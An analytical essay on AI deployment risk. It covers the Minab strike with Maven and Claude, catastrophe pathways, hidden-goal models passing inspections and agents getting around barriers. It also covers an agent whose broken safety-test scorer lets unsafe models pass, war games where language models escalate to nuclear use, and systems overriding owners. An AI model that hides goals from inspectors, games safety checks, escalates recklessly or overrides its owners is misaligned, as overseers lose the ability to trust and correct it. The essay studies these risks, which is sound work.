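Autonomous weapons have stricter rules. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive calls for realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt from review if a person supervises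 them, and this exemption could well cover a missile battery like the Patriot.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action. Software that recommends a target to an officer doesn't meet this definition, even if the officer nearly always agrees. Under official strategy, AI supports military personnel and people remain responsible for decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Being responsible for a decision doesn't ensure that a person has enough time and information to catch a mistake.

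The Pentagon also has an independent office for operational testing, which checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office and requires these tests before a major weapon goes into full production, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. But in May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using contractors, arguing that its work duplicated testing elsewhere. If he was right, the cut may have removed waste, but it came when the department was about to need far more testing of AI, and half as many people can't examine as many systems in the same depth.

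### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. Sources told the Washington Post that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, according to a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The US government has not officially accepted responsibility.

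American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help plan strikes. The system combines data from many sources and lets staff do in minutes what used to take hours or days. Anthropic's Claude is one component of it (Defense One, 2026). Futurism, relaying the New York Times, reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

In most accounts, the error began with outdated intelligence. The school had once been part of a military compound. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly created the target's coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school there, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who did not compare new images with old ones would have had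 little reason to doubt the target.

The military also appears to have missed a note saying that the site was a school, and the databases that held its target information had known flaws, according to The Decoder. In a CNN report that Egypt Independent reproduced, an official said that the failures went back years.

Other accounts give AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. According to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg's investigation also said that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated images and staff cuts. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and the headline names only AI, while the summary lists it as one of several causes.

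Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The company has an interest in saying so, but it could be right in a narrow sense. Software that correctly displays an outdated record is working as designed, and the result can still be a strike on a school. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

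Nobody has reported that Maven or Claude had an unintended goal. A system with exactly the intended tendencies could have passed on the same bad record, so on the public evidence misalignment was not a cause. Maven was worse than human analysts at recognising objects (about 60% accuracy compared with 84%, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times), but this may not have mattered much either. The mistake at Minab was about what a building was used for, and it came from old records that were wrong.

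It is harder to decide whether this was a bad deployment decision or an intelligence failure that happened to involve AI. Armed forces have made the same kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after targeting staff relied on outdated maps. If the officers at Central Command would have approved the school as a target just as readily with older tools, it would be wrong to blame the decision to use Maven.

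AI could have changed the outcome in two ways. Staff may have trusted the target because the system presented it, or they may have had too many targets to check. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a version of the second argument, that AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left less opportunity to verify it, even if it did not create that intelligence.

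The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If only one target in 1,000 had a record as wrong as the school's, there would have been about 13 such mistakes.

Staff could still have checked every target. If comparing old and new images took half an hour per target, about 21 analysts could have checked 340 targets in an eight-hour shift. The first day was much busier, but staff could have checked fixed sites before the war began. A shortage of time may therefore explain why nobody caught the mistake, but it doesn't excuse it. An organisation that speeds up one part of targeting needs to expand its checking too, because otherwise some of the extra speed comes from doing less checking.

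Much of this remains uncertain because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official said the delay was due to a need for further examination. The Pentagon had still not released them by October 23, according to EconoTimes. The public does not know why Maven recommended the school, if it did, whether anyone asked for a fresh look at the images, who could see the note, or whether the military had tested how Maven handled outdated records before using it at this pace. Knowing whether the military had done that testing would do the most to show whether the deployment decision was inappropriate.

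Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This could work well, since an automatic comparison with public maps might have flagged the school. But if the new checks use the same outdated databases, they will miss the same errors.

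## How could a deployment decision lead to a catastrophe?

The 737 MAX crashes, the deadliest of the five automation accidents, killed 346 people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, roughly 10,000 times as many. For a deployment decision to do that much harm, the failure would have to spread much further than in these accidents, happen in many places at once, or do its damage before anyone could stop it.

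### What makes a failure bigger

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems as *tightly coupled* when they have so little slack between parts that trouble in one quickly reaches the next. A factory that keeps a month's supply of parts can keep running during a problem at its supplier, while one that relies on a delivery every morning may have to stop the same day. Perrow expected serious accidents in systems that are both tightly coupled and too complex for anyone to foresee how their parts will interact. Chin summarises the theory as saying that small failures in such systems can combine into a catastrophe even if each component seems to work as intended. Testing an AI system on its own would not reveal such failures.

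Other researchers have objected that air traffic control is complex and tightly coupled, yet has had few serious accidents. Tight coupling doesn't make disaster inevitable, but it probably makes failures more harmful.

A flaw can also do more harm if many systems share it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Thousands of organisations can likewise use copies of one AI model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models.

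Suppose ten regions each have a 1% chance of a major blackout in any year. If the blackouts are independent, the chance that all ten regions have one in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten use the same AI model and a flaw in it is the only cause of blackouts, the chance is 1%. The average is the same, one regional blackout every ten years, but a region that loses power alone can get help from the other nine. Real systems would fall in between, since operators have different equipment and settings.

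The harm a failing system does depends on how fast it acts and how long people take to notice the failure, decide what to do and stop the system. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second for the 45 minutes it took staff to stop it. A person making one bad trade a minute would have made 45 in that time. Letting a system act without approval also removes the pause in which someone might object. A slower system can still do great damage if nobody stops it, as Robodebt did over several years.

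A threat model that ends in catastrophe needs several steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. If each of five steps has a one in ten chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. It therefore helps to look for the step least likely to follow from the one before. Catastrophe could come through nuclear warning, critical infrastructure, AI research, or a gradual handover of society's work to AI, and none of these four pathways has to begin with a misaligned system.

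### A false alarm in a nuclear crisis

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

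In a modern version, a country uses an AI system to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment. The system has worked well for years, but its developers could never test it on a real attack. During a crisis, it mistakes an unfamiliar pattern of heat and light for an attack, which it reports with high confidence. The duty officer sees one assessment instead of the separate sources that Petrov could compare, and passes it on. The country's leaders have perhaps ten minutes before the missiles would arrive. They launch their own, and the other country retaliates.

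The least certain step is the decision to launch. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and if he had relayed the alarm to his superiors as real, the Soviet leaders might still have waited for radar confirmation. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch so far. But even ten serious false alarms without a launch would not rule out, with 95% confidence, a one in four chance that each such alarm leads to a launch.

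In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, includes no way to check compliance, and does not cover the information behind the decision. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States had gone further, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

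A person in the loop can still act on bad information, as the strike on the school in Minab showed. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) warns that leaders may come to rely on AI advice and follow it with little thought, effectively leaving the system in charge. Governments may also see an advantage in giving up some control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control.

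Both studies used war games to test how language models behave when they make the decisions. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. One of the five lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues also caution that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results.

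Payne ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. To imitate miscommunication and technical failure, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. These accidents happened in 86% of the games.

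GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice. According to Payne's main text, the model chose a lower level of escalation both times and an accident raised it to all-out war, but two footnotes describe all-out war as the model's choice. In one of these games, the model had ordered several small nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets". If the main text is right, this game closely matches the nuclear pathway, because a malfunction turned a limited attack into a total one and nobody could intervene.

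GPT-5.2 also escalated much further when games had a deadline. Without one, it never went beyond the first level of nuclear use and lost every game to the other two models. With one, it won 75% of its games against them. A tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have judged it restrained, much as the first grid operator judged its system reliable after six weeks of mild weather.

These games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. The models had sole control, which the American and Chinese commitments are meant to prevent. The games had winners, so some of the aggression may have come from playing to win. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. The models were probably not free of misalignment either, since few governments would want an adviser that treats nuclear strikes as routine. The results are more useful as a warning that a few tests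 may not reveal how a model will behave under pressure.

### A blackout that spreads

On November 13, 2026, the FAA, which runs air traffic control, stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such halt since September 11, 2001. Roda reports in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked the failure behind the halt to AI, but it is still good evidence of how far a local fault can spread through a tightly coupled system.

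The trouble began while L3Harris, which runs the FAA's communications network, was replacing old copper lines with fibre. According to the FAA, equipment at two sites, in Texas and Arkansas, flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the network became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that control high-altitude flights (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Controllers had intermittent gaps in radar and radio contact with aircraft (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*). The backup communications ran on the same network, as Roda points out, so they were not an independent safeguard.

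The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the maker of the routers where the flooding began says its device worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA's head told Congress that a contractor had set off the halt by mistake while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). The FAA also switched off the function involved on more than 60 other routers from the same maker, evidently because it worried that they shared a flaw.

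About 12,462 flights were cancelled, though the FAA says the halt did not directly cause all of the cancellations. But aircraft already in the air landed safely using established procedures, and the network recovered once L3Harris blocked the two sites. The FAA could also safely keep other planes on the ground.

Three days before the failure, the FAA had expanded an AI planning system called SMART nationwide. Officials and the system's developer say it played no part. SMART draws on hundreds of data streams, such as weather forecasts and flight schedules. A team near Washington uses it to send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) quotes a letter in which House Democrats complained that front-line staff had little say in SMART's development and received limited training. Bad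 advice from this one team could reach controllers all over the country, but they could still reject it.

A failure in an electricity network could be more dangerous. Suppose several neighbouring grid operators use the same AI system to switch circuits, and all have removed the human veto. A large ice storm triggers the same flaw in every copy within minutes, and the systems overload lines and transformers across the region. Without electricity, mobile networks and water pumps stop once their backup power runs out, and repair crews struggle to communicate and find fuel. Large transformers can take many months to replace, so some areas have no power through the winter. People die from cold, unsafe water and lack of medical care.

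The long failure to recover is the least likely step in this chain. Grid operators have usually restored power to most customers within hours or days of a large blackout. To keep the power off for months, the AI systems would have to destroy a lot of equipment that is hard to replace, but grids have protective devices that disconnect equipment before it burns out. The danger is much greater if operators let the AI systems override those devices, or if so few staff remember how to run the grid by hand that operators cannot simply switch the systems off. Unlike the FAA, they could not safely wait with everything stopped, because hospitals and water systems need constant power.

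### An error that enters later models

AI companies use their own models to do research and write software. An ordinary mistake by a model in this work could affect later models.

Suppose an AI agent rewrites the program that scores a company's safety tests. The test environment sometimes shuts down when a model attempts a forbidden action, and the new program mistakenly counts these unfinished runs as passes. The company then tests a new model, which attempts forbidden actions in 80 of 1,000 runs. Sixty of those runs end in a shutdown, so the program reports only 20 failures. The true failure rate is 8%, but the company approves the model because the reported rate of 2% is below its 3% limit.

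Another AI model had reviewed the scoring program and missed the mistake, perhaps because it shared the first agent's blind spot. The company now lets the approved model write tests for its successor, and the new tests reuse the scoring program. Staff compare each result with earlier results that were wrong in the same way, so nothing looks unusual. Eventually a hospital group or an army relies on these results and gives one of the later models a high-stakes role.

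If the company also used the test scores as a reward in training, later models could learn to cause shutdowns. Those models would be misaligned, although the agent that made the original mistake was not. An investigator using the but-for test could reasonably blame both the misalignment and the decision to let an agent change the scoring program without adequate checks.

Errors can stay hidden like this in ordinary software. The day before the FAA's halt, Microsoft's online office services failed worldwide for about a day. According to Roda, Microsoft initially said that a previous network upgrade had introduced a fault that lay dormant until a later change exposed it. Microsoft says AI agents were not involved.

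The last step is the weakest, because a wrong safety score doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Someone would still have to use a model with the hidden flaw where that flaw could cause a catastrophe, perhaps through one of the other pathways, and the catastrophe would have to happen before anyone noticed the problem. Outside testers and customers might find it first. They would probably notice an error that made models less useful, but an error that hid a rare danger could last through many versions. They would also be less likely to catch the problem if the company used the flawed model only for its own work.

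### A handover without an accident

A society could also lose control of its institutions without any AI system malfunctioning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which describes this possibility, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If an institution treats these people badly enough, they can stop cooperating.

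The pathway begins with decisions that are easy to defend. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, and its competitors have to follow. A government agency does the same to clear a backlog. The agency can end up handing over most of its decisions without anyone ever deciding that it should. If each year it hands over a tenth of the decisions people still make, people make 90% of the decisions after one year, 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty.

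As more companies replace workers with AI systems, a larger share of income goes to the owners of those systems. Governments collect more of their revenue from those owners and less from wages, so they have less reason to listen to ordinary citizens. The owners can use their wealth to influence laws and the media, which makes the trend harder to reverse. A country that tries to slow down may fall behind its rivals. Eventually people may have little influence over the institutions they live under, even if each AI system does what its owner wants.

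The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people could not reverse the process. Citizens who lose their jobs can still vote, and they could vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. AI could also help them understand policies and organise. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last, because economic power can shape politics and governments would no longer depend on people's work. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious, saying that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

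This pathway is also hard to call a bad deployment decision. Each company may have excellent evidence that its system can do the job safely, so that no single decision is inappropriate. The harm comes from all the deployments together, and no company's tests would measure it. The threat is therefore closer to structural risk, unless someone is responsible for checking the combined effect and fails to do so.

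### The "state of vulnerability"

Apollo Research has a more general argument that increasing deployment will lead to disaster, whether or not AI systems are misaligned. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make it in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. It has five main premises:

1. AI systems will keep becoming more capable, including in ways that could help cause a loss of control.
2. Economic and strategic incentives will lead organisations to give these systems more important jobs and wider access and permissions.
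3. Society will therefore reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something sets it off.
4. Either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", meaning a malfunction without misalignment, could set it off.
5. Nobody can guarantee that neither will ever happen.

Stix and colleagues conclude that loss of control is likely to happen eventually unless safeguards keep preventing it. They use the term for both human extinction and events that cause great damage but that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. An argument that a containable event is likely does not show that extinction is equally likely, and they do not estimate the probability of either.

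The second and third premises predict how organisations will behave, and the evidence is mixed. The Pentagon's strategy and AI companies' use of models in their own research support the prediction. Stix and colleagues recommend limits on access and permissions, but expect growing incentives to weaken them. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down after incidents, and grid operators and hospitals usually need outside approval before handing over control. Governments could also keep AI away from a few especially dangerous jobs, such as launching nuclear weapons, while using it widely elsewhere.

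Some fields would probably reach a state of vulnerability more easily than others. Nuclear command would reach it as soon as a country let an AI system launch missiles, even if the system was not very capable. Society as a whole might never reach it if no system had broad enough access. The third premise therefore seems plausible for particular jobs, but less certain for all of society.

Stix and colleagues also suggest that a system could reach this state by gaining access that people never meant to give it. A system that did this deliberately would usually be misaligned already, so the claim that a malfunction alone would be enough to cause a catastrophe depends mainly on people granting the access themselves.

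The fifth premise is correct, since testing can't rule out every malfunction, but this doesn't mean that a catastrophic malfunction is likely. A 1% chance every year adds up to 63% over a century, while a one-in-a-million chance every year adds up to only about 0.01%. Any constant yearly chance, however small, makes the event almost certain in the very long run, but the chance may not stay constant. If it starts at 1% and halves each year, the total for all future years stays below 2%.

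Stix and colleagues reply that the risk can change whenever the system or its setting changes. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice". New models arrive every few weeks, so a developer can't assume that last year's improvements still apply. Whether the total risk stays small depends on how well organisations learn from near misses and whether they retain those lessons when they replace a model.

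The fourth premise also needs more support than it gets. Stix and colleagues give an example of a pure malfunction in which older GPT models responded to a particular rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute". An error like that is easy to survive if someone can switch the system off, because a malfunctioning system has no reason to resist, whereas one with a hidden goal might resist or wait until nobody can stop it.

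A malfunction is much more likely to be enough to cause a catastrophe when people have no time to switch the AI system off, as in a nuclear launch, or when switching it off would itself do great harm. For example, a grid operator that no longer has staff who can run the network by hand might have to choose between a faulty AI system and no electricity.

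## Would solving alignment remove this risk?

If bad deployment decisions and misalignment are separate threats, fixing one should leave much of the other in place. A perfect alignment method would have saved the second grid operator's region, but it might not have helped the first operator's region at all, because that system already had the aim its developers gave it. How much it would have helped there depends on what people mean by solving alignment.

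### What counts as solved

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a system aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. Read literally, this makes almost any harmful mistake a case of misalignment. The first operator's system misread the frozen sensors and disconnected three healthy lines, which nobody intended, so that error would count. Solving alignment would then mean building a system that never makes a harmful mistake. That would leave no malfunctions, but only because they had been defined as misalignment.

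It is more useful to call alignment solved when developers can reliably build systems with the intended goals and tendencies, and can tell when they have succeeded. Such a system could still misread a sensor. Its owner could still give it the wrong job, as the Australian government did with income averaging, or records that list a school as part of a military compound. Stix and colleagues likewise expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers solve alignment.

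Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI, where a catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Only one of the five, a takeover by misaligned AI, requires misalignment. The others are misuse of aligned systems, a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that weakens society until it collapses, and a gradual transfer of power to systems that each do what people ask. The list supports the view that alignment is not enough to prevent catastrophe. It gives weaker support for treating bad deployment decisions as a separate threat, because none of the other four risks is a clear case of an organisation trusting a system it hasn't tested.

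Solving alignment could increase the harm from malfunctions if organisations responded by trusting AI with more critical jobs. Suppose they let AI do 50 such jobs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous malfunction in any year. They should expect one disaster every 20 years. If solving alignment leads them to hand over 500 such jobs, they should expect one every two years.

### Systems that turn down unsafe work

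An aligned system that understood its own limits could also prevent some bad deployment decisions. The first operator's system might have warned the managers that it had never handled an ice storm and asked them to keep the veto. Tests would also be more informative, because testers would not have to worry that the system was behaving well only for the test. The operator would still need a great many trials to rule out rare failures.

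How much a system's refusals reduce this risk depends on how often it recognises a job it can't do safely, and on whether the organisation accepts the refusal. Suppose organisations offer a system 100 jobs, 20 of which it can't do safely. It recognises and declines 14 of those 20, but in four cases the organisation overrules it or buys another product that will take the job. Those four and the six it failed to recognise make ten unsafe deployments, half as many as there would have been without any refusals.

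These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. But the six unrecognised jobs may well include the most dangerous ones, since a system is least likely to detect a hazard unlike any it has encountered. The first grid system, for example, would have needed the information that sensors can freeze to detect the hazard in its job.

People also might not listen. Morton Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger, and their managers withdrew the advice. Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that its employees found more usable, which lacked the training in accepting impossible tasks. A system that declines unsafe jobs will probably also decline some safe ones, and customers will complain about those.

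Some people who worry about misalignment would also dislike a system that overrides its owner's instructions whenever it thinks it knows better. It may be safer for the system to explain its doubts and leave the choice to its owner. The owner's deployment decision would then be better informed, but it could still be a bad one.

### A careful organisation and a deceptive system

Careful deployment would prevent some of the harm from misalignment, as a sealed test environment would have done at Anthropic. However, a capable system with a hidden goal might pass every reasonable check, so a careful organisation could still put it in charge of a power grid.

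Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system has a hidden goal. Systems without one always pass inspection, and systems with one pass 95% of the time because they recognise the inspection and behave well during it. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 without a hidden goal would pass, along with 95 of the 100 that have one. The chance that a system that passed has a hidden goal is therefore 95/995, or about 9.5%, barely below the original 10%. An inspection that caught half of the systems with hidden goals would lower it to about 5.3%. Repeating the same inspection would add little, since a system that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

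The usual reply is that nobody has to deploy the system. An organisation that puts it in charge of a grid based on such an inspection doesn't have enough evidence given what could go wrong, so it bears some of the blame.

The reply seems right about high-stakes roles, but it has a price.

Suppose an AI system would save 1,000 lives a year across a national hospital network. There is a 9.5% chance that it has a hidden goal and, if it does, a 1% chance each year that it causes a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 0.095 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 950 lives a year, which is slightly fewer than the system would save. If the yearly chance of disaster were 2%, the expected loss would be 1,900 lives a year, nearly twice the number saved. Nobody knows these probabilities, and a hospital network that refuses the system may be giving up 1,000 lives a year to avoid a danger that doesn't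 exist.

An organisation that follows the standard loses much less where it can get most of the benefit another way, for example by letting the system advise doctors who make the decisions. For low-stakes jobs, the standard requires little evidence and the organisation loses almost nothing. It loses the most where a job is dangerous, the benefits are large and only an unsupervised system can provide them. A rival may also deploy anyway, in which case an organisation that refuses gives up the benefits without removing all of the danger.

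Refusing to deploy a model also doesn't prevent harm that starts before deployment. A developer has to run a model to train and test it, and OpenAI's agents had already misbehaved in training. The developer could decline to train such a model, but a hospital or grid operator that declines to buy it has no control over what happens in the developer's data centre.

### Limiting what the system can reach

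An organisation can apply the limits that Stix and colleagues recommend even if it doesn't know why a system might fail. The limits cover deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the system's job and setting. An army that uses AI only to transcribe old archives runs a different risk from one that uses it for targeting, although both uses are military. Affordances are the tools and connections through which a system can affect the world, and permissions are what it is allowed to do with them. For instance, a system might be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish any.

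Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the job requires each affordance, then considering every action that affordance would make possible. Permissions should be the minimum the job requires, a long-standing rule in computer security. They also recommend that organisations repeat this review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. A token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS whatever the agent's reason for using it.

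If organisations relax these limits as systems improve, as Stix and colleagues expect, they will weaken their protection against both malfunctions and misalignment. A more advanced system might also persuade people to give it more access, or get around the limits, as OpenAI's agents have already done with one set of barriers. This is mainly a problem with misaligned systems, since a system that has only misread a sensor has no reason to argue for wider permissions.

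### Making someone show that it is safe

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The operator has to show that the platform is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe.

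A safety case would have exposed the first grid operator's mistake quickly, because someone would have had to write down why six weeks of mild weather was enough. For misalignment, a developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but it stops working as models improve. The third is hard to support because a deceptive model could appear aligned.

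Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades.

Certification gives the decision to deploy to an outside body, as when a regulator approves an airliner before it carries passengers. This discourages hasty deployment because the organisation that gains from the launch no longer judges the evidence, although the FAA delegated much of that assessment to Boeing itself. Certification suits products that stay the same for years, which AI models rarely do. A certifier is also no more able than anyone else to detect a hidden goal, unless it has better tests or access to the developer's records.

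### Liability, insurance and reporting

An insurer that would have to pay for a blackout has a good reason to ask about winter testing. But according to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under "silent coverage", meaning policies that were priced without considering AI. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but together they suggest that insurers aren't yet checking very carefully how policyholders manage AI risk.

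Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which protects them but leaves their customers without cover. Trout and colleagues would rather have insurers test systems and use the results to set prices. Operators with poor evidence of safety would then pay more or get no cover. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, which has a commercial interest in this proposal.

Insurance is less promising for catastrophes. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. A deceptive system could also pass an insurer's tests as easily as anyone else's. Trout and colleagues suggest covering losses of control or the collapse of critical infrastructure through special arrangements such as a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. A backstop would help victims,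 but it could make developers less careful if they expected taxpayers to cover the worst losses.

Incident reports help with both threats by letting organisations learn from each other's failures. After the containment failures of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. Visibility into internal use matters most for misalignment, because outsiders otherwise see little of what a model does before release.

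### Europe's duties on deployers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on organisations that use AI, which it calls deployers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the strictest rules cover high-risk uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger lives. The grid operators' systems would probably count as high-risk. However, a July 2026 amendment changed the definition of a safety component, and the law firm Abreu Advogados advises companies to check whether their systems still meet it.

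The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

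The first operator's decision to remove the veto would have been hard to reconcile with the oversight duty. Its mild-weather trial would have been easier to defend under Article 26, which does not require deployers to test a system for their own conditions. The Act leaves most testing to the provider, which assesses its own compliance for most high-risk uses. A deployer could therefore follow the instructions and still use a system that the provider had never tested in winter. The duty to suspend use applies whether the cause is a malfunction or a hidden goal, but only once someone has reason to suspect a problem.

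None of these duties is in force yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 (A&O Shearman, 2026).

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were available, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates.

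Systems already in use by the deadline are generally exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. This spares organisations from reassessing everything at once, but it also gives them a reason to install systems before the deadline and then avoid major improvements.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed its requirements. The delay won't fix the requirements if they are excessive, and it will leave Europe without them for longer than planned if they are reasonable. The Act also excludes military systems, so it would not apply to one that helps a government decide whether it is under nuclear attack.

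### California and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of the most advanced models. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and send summaries to the state of their assessments of that risk from internal use of their models. The law therefore covers some of the harm that could begin before release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground.

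SB 53 covers misalignment better than malfunction. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A month-long blackout caused by a model misreading sensors could easily do that much harm without meeting any of those conditions. The law also places no duties on the grid operator.

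The federal government's arrangement began with an executive order on June 2, 2026, which tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and use it to decide which models are "covered". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

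Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in both *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) independently reached much the same conclusion.

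The description seems fair, because a request is hard to treat as optional when the government making it has just forced a competitor's models off the market, even if no law requires anyone to agree. Conner does not object to the government having some power to restrict dangerous models, but wants Congress to define that power, with public disclosure and court review.

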